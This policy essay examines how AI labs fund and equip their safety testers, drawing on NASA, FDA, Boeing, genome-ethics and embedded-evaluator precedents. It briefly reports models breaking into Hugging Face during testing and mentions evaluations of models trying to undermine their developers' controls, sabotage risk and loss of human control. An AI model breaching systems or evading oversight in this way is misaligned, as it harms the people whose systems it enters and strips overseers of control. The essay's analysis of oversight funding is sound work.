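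Under the 2025 framework, every covered model has to go through OpenAI's automated tests before deployment. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or long sessions with human experts, happen only if the advisory group recommends them. If the automated test results stay below the warning levels, the group may conclude that no more testing is necessary. The framework sets no minimum number of days or chips for either kind of testing.

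Anthropic loosened its testing rules after finding them hard to keep. Its first policy set a three-month interval between rounds of testing, and in 2024 the company reported finishing one round three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. It also dropped a detailed requirement to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, saying that specific methods go out of date. The reason for the longer interval is believable, because testers who are always preparing the next round have no time to improve the tests. But a lab that writes its own rules can change them when it has too few testers, whereas a drug plant with too few chemists has to hire more or make fewer tablets.

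Testers' budgets depend more on what happens when they can't reach an answer than on the official timetable. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. If that were a firm rule, an executive who underfunded the testers would have to pay for extra safeguards or postpone the launch, and better tests would often be the cheapest option. But OpenAI gives it only as an example of its caution. Anthropic did something similar in early 2026. It found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage without confirming that they had.

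Anthropic credits its older, firmer policy with getting safety work done. In its current policy, it calls this effect a "forcing function" and tries to preserve it by publishing a roadmap of goals for "work that would otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but by April 2026 it had met two of them. This is some evidence that deadlines help safety work get resources inside a lab, though it comes from the company that set the goals.

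### Rules that bend to competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their conditions for blocking a model. OpenAI used to say it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported when the policy changed. It can now lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk had not risen meaningfully. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its commitment to delay has applied mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong protections too.

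Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument. A drug maker doesn't face the same problem, because the FDA can stop its competitors too. But the argument makes a veto less useful for getting resources. A head of testing can no longer insist on getting her chips before a model is released if the company can answer that a rival released one last week.

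### Blocking a model before its release

A model may do harm before it is released, unlike a drug sitting in a warehouse. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a check just before launch would have come too late. Labs could again copy drug law, under which the quality unit can reject ingredients and half-made material as well as finished drugs.

OpenAI's framework has one such earlier barrier, a required halt to development at the "Critical" level. The company slowed Astra's training in August 2026 when the model seemed close to that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had reached the level for hacking. The barrier clearly had some effect, but OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached the level and what protection would be enough, and by then it was already rewriting the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging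 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework, most of which dated from 2023, a poor fit for its new systems.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. If a lab enforced that, a shortage of safety staff would delay capability researchers, who have much more influence over compute than the sales department does. Those researchers would also have a strong interest in keeping the documents short.

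### A model has no specification

The company and the regulator had agreed on the 95% limit years before the quality unit rejected the tablets at 93.8%, so the unit didn't have to persuade anyone that the limit was right. Nobody can write an equivalent limit for whether a new model will deceive its developers. OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold "holistically", from all the available evidence, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle the question. A tester who objects to a launch is therefore offering an opinion, and an executive who disagrees can overrule her without breaking any rule.

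A new model is also more like a new drug than a new batch of an existing one. Each batch is a copy of a product that has already been through clinical trials, so the company's own quality unit can compare it with the original. For a new drug, the law requires the FDA, rather than the company, to decide whether it can be sold. Small updates to an existing model are more like batches, and a lab could reasonably let an internal unit approve or reject them against a written standard.

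Safeguards can have specifications too. A lab could require that a filter stop 99% of a secret set of attacks, and give the testers the power to block a launch at 98%. The capability team would then want the testers to have enough staff to run the set quickly. Tests for hidden aims don't yet allow a fixed pass mark like this, and Anthropic dropped its fixed tests partly because the best tests change often. A lab could still set the testers' time and chips before anyone sees the results, let them choose the tests, and delay the launch by one day for every day that the chips arrive late.

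## Paying for oversight from a separate source

Testers who can delay a launch still need staff and compute, and in many organisations the project they test pays for both. The project's manager then treats testing like any other expense and buys less of it when money is short.

Suppose a rocket programme pays a safety office $8 million a year for 40 engineers. The programme is running late, and its manager offers to pay for only 30 next year. The head of the safety office has no other money, so she has to let ten people go or find them work on another programme. She also has to consider that if she delays a test flight, the manager may decide that 25 engineers are enough for the year after.

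The best experiment on paying for oversight separately took place in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, put about half of 473 plants under a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to check than an opinion about whether an AI model has hidden aims, because a second technician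 can repeat the measurement.

### NASA before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, gave a chapter of its report to "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commission had realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference the night before the launch, when engineers argued about whether the O-rings would work in the cold.

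NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety and quality across the agency, had a staff of 20 at headquarters. One spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, lost safety and quality staff while the number of flights was rising. The Commission gave no headcount for Marshall, but figures released by Senator Al Gore that spring showed that NASA as a whole had cut its safety and quality staff by about 70% since 1970. The end of the Apollo Moon programme presumably explains some of that cut.

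Reporting lines made the shortage worse. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development, and most safety offices at the Kennedy Space Center reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and its managers seem to have concluded that routine flights needed less checking. The Commission thought this was backwards, because more flights meant more faults to track before the next one.

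Nobody put the joint damage from each flight into a table, though one engineer could probably have done it in a day. On the first nine flights, NASA found heat damage or leaking gas at only one of the joints that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, it found such problems on more than half of the flights. Marshall's quality director told the Commission that his staff had the data and that it was "a matter of assembling that data".

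The safety staff also made mistakes. In 1983 the safety director at NASA's Johnson Space Center submitted the rule change that ended Marshall's duty to report most flight-safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. He later said he had been trying to streamline the system.

### Buying safety before Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with its own workforce, independent of NASA's programmes. NASA created the office within months, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its head had no direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called in a report for NASA to centralise funding for its safety organisations, but NASA didn't do so.

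Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA but found many of the problems the Rogers Commission had described. A programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from the safety office at its NASA centre. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that programmes therefore sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one.

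At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at important points in the safety process. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent, but part of what he reviewed was his own work.

The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis. They could either approve the programme's figures without checking them or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information. Paying their salaries from headquarters would have solved only part of this problem, because they also needed their own engineers, laboratories and data, much as testers at an AI lab need chips.

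The Board looked at organisations that had done better, including the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE keeps technical decisions and their funding away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the Board considered it relatively immune to budget pressure. The Navy's reactor programme works similarly, and its director serves for at least eight years. That programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

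The third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and had about 3,200 staff and its own laboratories. It follows each launch from the design stage and finishes with a formal letter stating that the rocket is ready. Launches checked this way failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the checking, but some of the gap may come from differences in the rockets and in how much the customers spent on them. The Air Force pays for the checks itself and loses an expensive satellite if they miss something, so it has a strong reason to pay for an honest answer, while a programme manager with a launch date to meet may not.

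The Board recommended a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and waivers (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick.

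### What NASA built, and how well it lasted

NASA announced its Engineering and Safety Center in July 2003, a month before the Board reported. The centre has a small core staff at Langley in Virginia and borrows specialists from the rest of NASA, companies and universities. It can run its own tests, so it doesn't have to accept a programme's numbers. Its money comes from headquarters through the office of the chief engineer, so a programme manager can't end an awkward study by refusing to pay for it.

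The technical authority followed in 2005, and NASA soon split it into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's rules require the agency to fund the people who hold this authority independently of the programmes they check. If one of them disagrees with a programme manager, each takes the dispute up a separate chain of command, as far as the head of NASA if necessary.

The separation has to be maintained, because giving one experienced person two jobs is cheaper than finding two people. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the NASA office in charge of the new Moon rocket and capsule. The rule requiring independence was still in force, but the people who held the office's engineering and safety authority also had programme jobs, with responsibility for cost and schedule. The auditors pointed out that the same kind of conflict had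 contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The system has also worked under pressure. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts because of problems with its thrusters, although Boeing thought it was safe to carry them. The technical authorities had a formal say in that decision, but NASA's managers may well have decided the same without them because the agency had already lost two shuttles.

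Headquarters funding protects a safety office from programme managers but not from cuts to the headquarters budget. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by about a quarter, to $18.8 billion. The account that pays for the technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center, along with security, computing and other shared services, would have fallen by nearly a third, from about $3.1 billion to $2.1 billion. Such an account is an easy target because it looks like overhead and isn't tied to a particular mission. Congress rejected most of the overall cut in January 2026 and gave NASA about $24.4 billion.

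By then roughly 4,000 people, a fifth of NASA's workforce, had taken offers to leave. The Engineering and Safety Center uses central funding to pay for specialists, in fields such as parachutes and batteries, who are employed by other parts of NASA. If those specialists leave, the center can lose much of its expertise even if its own budget isn't cut.

### Boeing's own certifiers

By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying that each aircraft design meets its safety rules. Boeing has paid the salaries of well over a thousand engineers and inspectors who approved designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

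The regulator has practical reasons for this. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than an outsider could, and they see problems early.

They also report pressure from colleagues. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In that survey, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 such employees, and 35% raised concerns about their independence. With so few interviews, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

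Neither survey had a comparison group. Independently paid checkers, including government employees, can still face pressure from managers who want to please the company. The same congressional investigation described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Boeing later moved supervision of these employees from its business units to managers responsible for the delegated work. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that the change had reduced opportunities for interference but still left room for retaliation, particularly over salaries and the order in which Boeing would furlough people. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

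In January 2024, a few weeks before the review panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped Boeing's production, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one 737. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certifiers to sign off an aircraft the certifier had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume final certification of some aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors. A separate settlement with the Justice Department required Boeing to spend more on compliance and safety.

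At most AI labs, the company's own paid employees test its models. This is close to Boeing's arrangement, except that no regulator has delegated the work to the labs or can take it back. A lab could try having outside testers examine every second model update, to see whether its own testers find as many faults as the outsiders do.

### Who pays, equips and admits evaluators at AI labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. He compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's earlier outside testing, which included evaluations of early versions of its models before launch. An outsider who only tests a model can't see how the company trained it or what the company's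 monitors caught.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its part in OpenAI's November pilot, which involves four organisations. The nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI pays for the compute, supplies the devices and workspace, must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The study therefore still depends on OpenAI's chips and permission, even though Transluce can pay its staff without OpenAI's help.

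Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement for anyone interested in resources. Internal auditors have a similar duty to tell the board what they couldn't examine, but here the public can also read the list. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

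Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods their developers use to control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo and OpenAI showing that OpenAI supplies the tools and compute for the first stage.

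| Evaluator and host | Scale | What the host supplies | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Compute, devices, workspace | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Tools and compute | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
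| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Equipment, workspace, internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

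Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the project. Nightingale's researchers think this may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

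OpenAI has good reasons for some of its caution. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. An outside group that held unreleased models on its own servers would attract thieves. Working on the lab's premises and equipment reduces that danger but also gives the lab control over everything the evaluators use.

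The choice of evaluator also affects what the public learns. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very valuable, but its role is closer to that of extra safety staff than an outside check.

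### Anthropic and the $1 billion evaluator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who can't own Anthropic's shares or depend on it financially. METR's team began work in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

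A second arrangement is harder to reconcile with that requirement. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

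Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or roughly 1% of what it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose the contract. But the team that does the evaluations might not survive without it, and its staff will know that. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, and a damning report on Claude's safety would hurt that business.

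Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside from an audit.

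This is a fair description of METR's position, but it doesn't mean METR will go easy on Anthropic. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Early in the year, METR had also examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. These reports are encouraging, but they come from a period when the labs had public reasons to look cooperative.

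Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Banks also pay for their own supervision through fees, but the supervisor sets the fee and a bank can't dismiss the examiners. Amodei (2026) seems to accept the need for something firmer, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in legislation. Under a six-week pilot, a lab can wait until the evaluators leave before doing something they would question. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

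Evaluators need resources as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said how many chips its evaluators can use. A lab could give evaluators excellent access and still make them wait for compute in the same queue as its own safety researchers.

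### Compute from outside the labs

Governments and donors can pay for safety research without asking a lab's executives. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, so a lab can't cut its salaries. But it still needs the labs to give it access to their models. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.5 in 2026, the institute couldn't properly test whether the model's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed a fix, but the institute couldn't check it.

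Outside compute is also small by the labs' standards. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips that safety researchers can use free of charge. An A100 has about a third of the processing speed of an H100, so the cluster equals roughly 80 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That year, the British institute and its partners launched a fund called the Alignment Project, which offered researchers up to £5 million of Amazon cloud computing. That is about $6.7 million, enough to run some 300 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour.

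Small clusters can do useful work on small models. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built needed about 75 chip-hours of training for each failing they tried to fix, so a cluster of a few hundred chips could support thousands of these attempts a year. Researchers can publish such work freely, and they won't lose their chips to a product launch halfway through. They can also study open-weight models in detail, because the developers of those models publish the files needed to run them.

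Donors would need far more money to fund work on the largest models. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $370 million a year at $2.50 an hour each. A large government or the OpenAI Foundation could afford that, but most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so it would be an awkward source of money for research that might slow OpenAI down. Outside researchers would also need the unreleased models, and labs have strong security reasons not to copy those onto outside servers.

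A donor could instead pay for extra chips inside a lab, reserved for its safety team, but the lab could then reduce its own contribution. If a safety team has 5,000 chips and a foundation pays for 2,000 more, an executive can move 2,000 of the original chips to a product team, leaving the safety team with 5,000. The foundation could make its gift conditional on the lab keeping up its own contribution, but then someone would have to audit the lab's compute to check that it had.

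### Separate money, same building

Outside evaluators are more independent than employees but know less about the lab's models. An employee who has worked on a model for a year knows which test results to distrust and whom to ask about them. Six visitors with a list of approved contacts have to spend part of their four months learning this. Outsiders also learn only what the lab records or lets people tell them, and much of what goes wrong in training comes up first in conversation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems that assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company's tests don't work.

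NASA's technical authorities avoid much of the trade-off between independence and access because they work for NASA but aren't paid by the programmes they check. They sit near the engineers, attend the same meetings and can look at the same data. A lab could copy this without waiting for a law. Its board could approve a separate annual budget for the testers' positions and chips, and let the head of testing spend it without asking the research executives. The testers would keep their access to unreleased models and the people who train them. Outside evaluators could then spend their limited time checking the testers' work and confirming that the testers had received the chips the board approved.

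The board would have to avoid taking money from that budget in a bad year, and it would need a way to decide how large the budget should be. NASA's headquarters fund pays for engineers and tests whose costs people can estimate from decades of spaceflight. A lab's board would have no such history, and the head of testing and the research executives would probably propose very different numbers.

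## Fixed shares and minimum budgets

A board that gives its head of testing a separate budget still has to decide the size of that budget. It can argue about the amount every year, which puts the testers back in an ordinary budget contest, or it can adopt a rule. Four kinds of rule are common: a share of what the organisation has now, a share of what it had on some past date, a fixed amount, or enough to do a list of jobs. At a company that hardly grows, the first three give similar amounts. AI labs grow so quickly that the type of rule can matter more than the percentage in it.

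### Shares of a growing total

Suppose a lab's compute triples every year. It uses 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27, or 40 units over the four years. If it promises its safety team 20% of the first year's compute each year, the team gets 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total, which is 2% of what the lab used.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
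| 20% of current compute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's compute | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Floor of 0.3 units a year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Enough to test four models a year, if the cost per model doubles annually | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.5% |

By the fourth year, the team with 20% of the first year's compute has 0.7% of the total, even though the lab has kept its promise. OpenAI worded its Superalignment pledge this way, as a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Compute may more than triple each year at some labs. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from $1.39 billion a quarter to $5.56 billion. If a lab's compute quadrupled every year, it would use 85 times its first year's compute over four years, and the same promise would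 come to less than 1% of that total.

A share based on the lab's past compute protects a safety team when the company shrinks. If the lab lost half its compute in a bad year, a team with a share of current compute would lose half its chips too, perhaps just as executives were becoming more willing to take risks.

An absolute floor gives the same protection and is easier to check, because an auditor can count chip-hours without knowing the lab's total. But it goes out of date quickly. In the example, a floor of 0.3 units is 30% of the lab's compute in the first year, which few executives would accept, and about 1% in the fourth.

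A budget sized to workload follows need most closely and suits testing and monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring already works roughly this way, since it grows with the activity it covers. The weakness of such a budget is that a manager who wants to save money can shorten the list of tasks it is based on. Nobody can write such a list for an open research problem like detecting hidden aims, so a share of the lab's current resources, with a minimum for bad years, probably suits that kind of work better.

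### The call for a third

The best-known proposal for a safety share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on big technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported, a week before the first international AI safety summit, that the paper's authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

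The paper doesn't calculate the one-third figure. It says that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, although the other two-thirds would be twice as much. The third would also have to cover all the work Bengio and colleagues list: honesty, robustness, interpretability, bias, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. A lab could spend all of it on this work and leave very little for the problem Superalignment was set up to solve.

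Other scientists soon repeated the figure with different wording. At IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, scientists asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, without mentioning ethical use. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, that the companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety research. That is a bigger demand, because if a lab uses 60% of its compute for R&D, a third of R&D compute is only 20% of the total.

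No leading lab appears to have adopted the one-third figure in any form. CBS News asked the labs Hinton had criticised how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic later estimated its share at 6% of research compute. That share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, was an obvious place for a joint promise on safety compute. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitoring, audits and board oversight, but Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to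 ‘monitor model safety’*), but those auditors will have no safety share to check.

Later proposals mostly dispute the one-third figure by choosing another number or trigger. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests a quarter of compute, starting when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. The analogy is loose, because a reactor's safety spending goes largely on concrete, pumps and backup systems that engineers know how to build. That is closer to a lab's spending on filters and monitors than to its spending on alignment research.

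The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and moving resources away from the dangerous activities only if a lab crosses one, rather than requiring a standing share for safety. This avoids paying for safety work that may prove unnecessary. But a lab that waits for the threshold will have to find researchers, design experiments and reassign chips in a hurry, whereas a standing budget would have paid for some of that preparation in advance.

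### Five per cent for the ethics of the genome

A fixed share for studying a technology's harms has been tried in genetics. In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that the programme would spend part of its money on the ethical, legal and social effects of its science. It began with about 3%, and in 1993 Congress wrote a minimum of 5% into law. Because the share applied to each year's budget, the amount grew as the budget did. The institutes' genome budget rose from about $60 million in 1990 to more than $400 million in 2002, which raised the value of a 5% share from about $3 million to more than $20 million.

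The money built up a field of research that had barely existed. Scholars studied how people react to genetic test results, who should see those results, and whether insurers and employers would use them to deny people coverage or jobs. That work helped make the case for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008, though patient groups and several members of Congress had campaigned for such a law for years.

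The main criticism was that the share funded research but gave the researchers no power over decisions. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained that the programme had no proper way to turn its findings into policy. Sceptics called it a full-employment scheme for bioethicists. Others noticed that scholars funded by the genome project seldom asked whether the project was a good idea. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, wrote in her 1999 book *The Clone Age* that Watson had said he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done.

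An AI lab could easily reproduce this by giving a safety team a generous share of its chips and publishing the team's papers, without changing its model launch dates. The papers might still be useful, as some of the genome research was, but the chips wouldn't give the team any say over a launch.

The 1993 law also had a sensible exception. The director could skip the minimum for ethics research in a year with too few proposals that met the usual scientific standards, but had to certify the shortage to Congress. A lab could adopt the same rule and have the head of safety certify to the board when she can't use her full share well. The decision would then not rest with a research executive who has an interest in taking the chips back.

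### How drug user fees protect the old money

A minimum for new funding does little good if the organisation quietly cuts existing funding. Congress faced this problem in 1992, when it let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews of new medicines. The companies were willing to pay for extra reviewers, but they did not want Congress to cut the agency's ordinary funding by the same amount and leave reviews as slow as before.

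The law therefore has two triggers. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's regular appropriation above a set level, and the agency must also keep spending a minimum amount of that appropriation on drug reviews. Since 1997 the second trigger has compared current spending with spending in that year, adjusted for inflation, and allowed a shortfall of up to 3%. If the shortfall is larger, the agency loses fee income, which gives officials a strong reason to protect the regular funding.

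As intended, the fees let the FDA hire many more reviewers and decide on new drugs much faster. But the trigger protected only spending on drug reviews. In 2002 the General Accounting Office reported that the FDA had cut staff in its other programmes, partly because it had to keep up that spending while its regular funding failed to cover pay rises. Until that year the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring side effects after a drug went on sale. A lab could similarly meet a floor for alignment research by taking compute from monitoring.

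The date of the baseline also matters. The FDA's baseline is adjusted for inflation, which keeps pace with salaries but not with a growing workload, and fees now pay for well over half the cost of its drug reviews. At a lab, such a baseline would fail within a year or two. Suppose a foundation pays for 2,000 extra chips on condition that the lab keeps providing the safety team with 5,000 of its own. If the lab has 100,000 chips, that is 5% of its total, but if it has 300,000 a year later, it can meet the condition with 1.7%. The foundation would need to tie the baseline to the lab's total, or accept that its gift will gradually replace money the lab would otherwise have spent.

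In 2002 Congress also began adjusting the fees for workload, so they rose when companies submitted more applications. This is easy for drug reviews because both sides can count the applications. A lab could count models, updates and monitored agents in the same way.

### What a larger share might buy

Neither of these precedents shows how much safety research a lab ought to fund. Gan uses a model to try to answer that question for a single lab during an 18-month "takeoff period". At the start of this period, AI can fully automate coding, and by the end it outperforms the best human experts. The lab begins with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.

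The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger rises as AI models improve. Some of it adds up each month an AI model of a given ability is in use, and some comes from each step up in ability, however fast the lab takes it. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. With the starting split, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%.

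A regulator then tries to lower that chance without asking too much of customers. In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have got from AI services during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late. If customers provide all the extra safety compute, the best plans Gan found give these results:

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
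|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| One fixed share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
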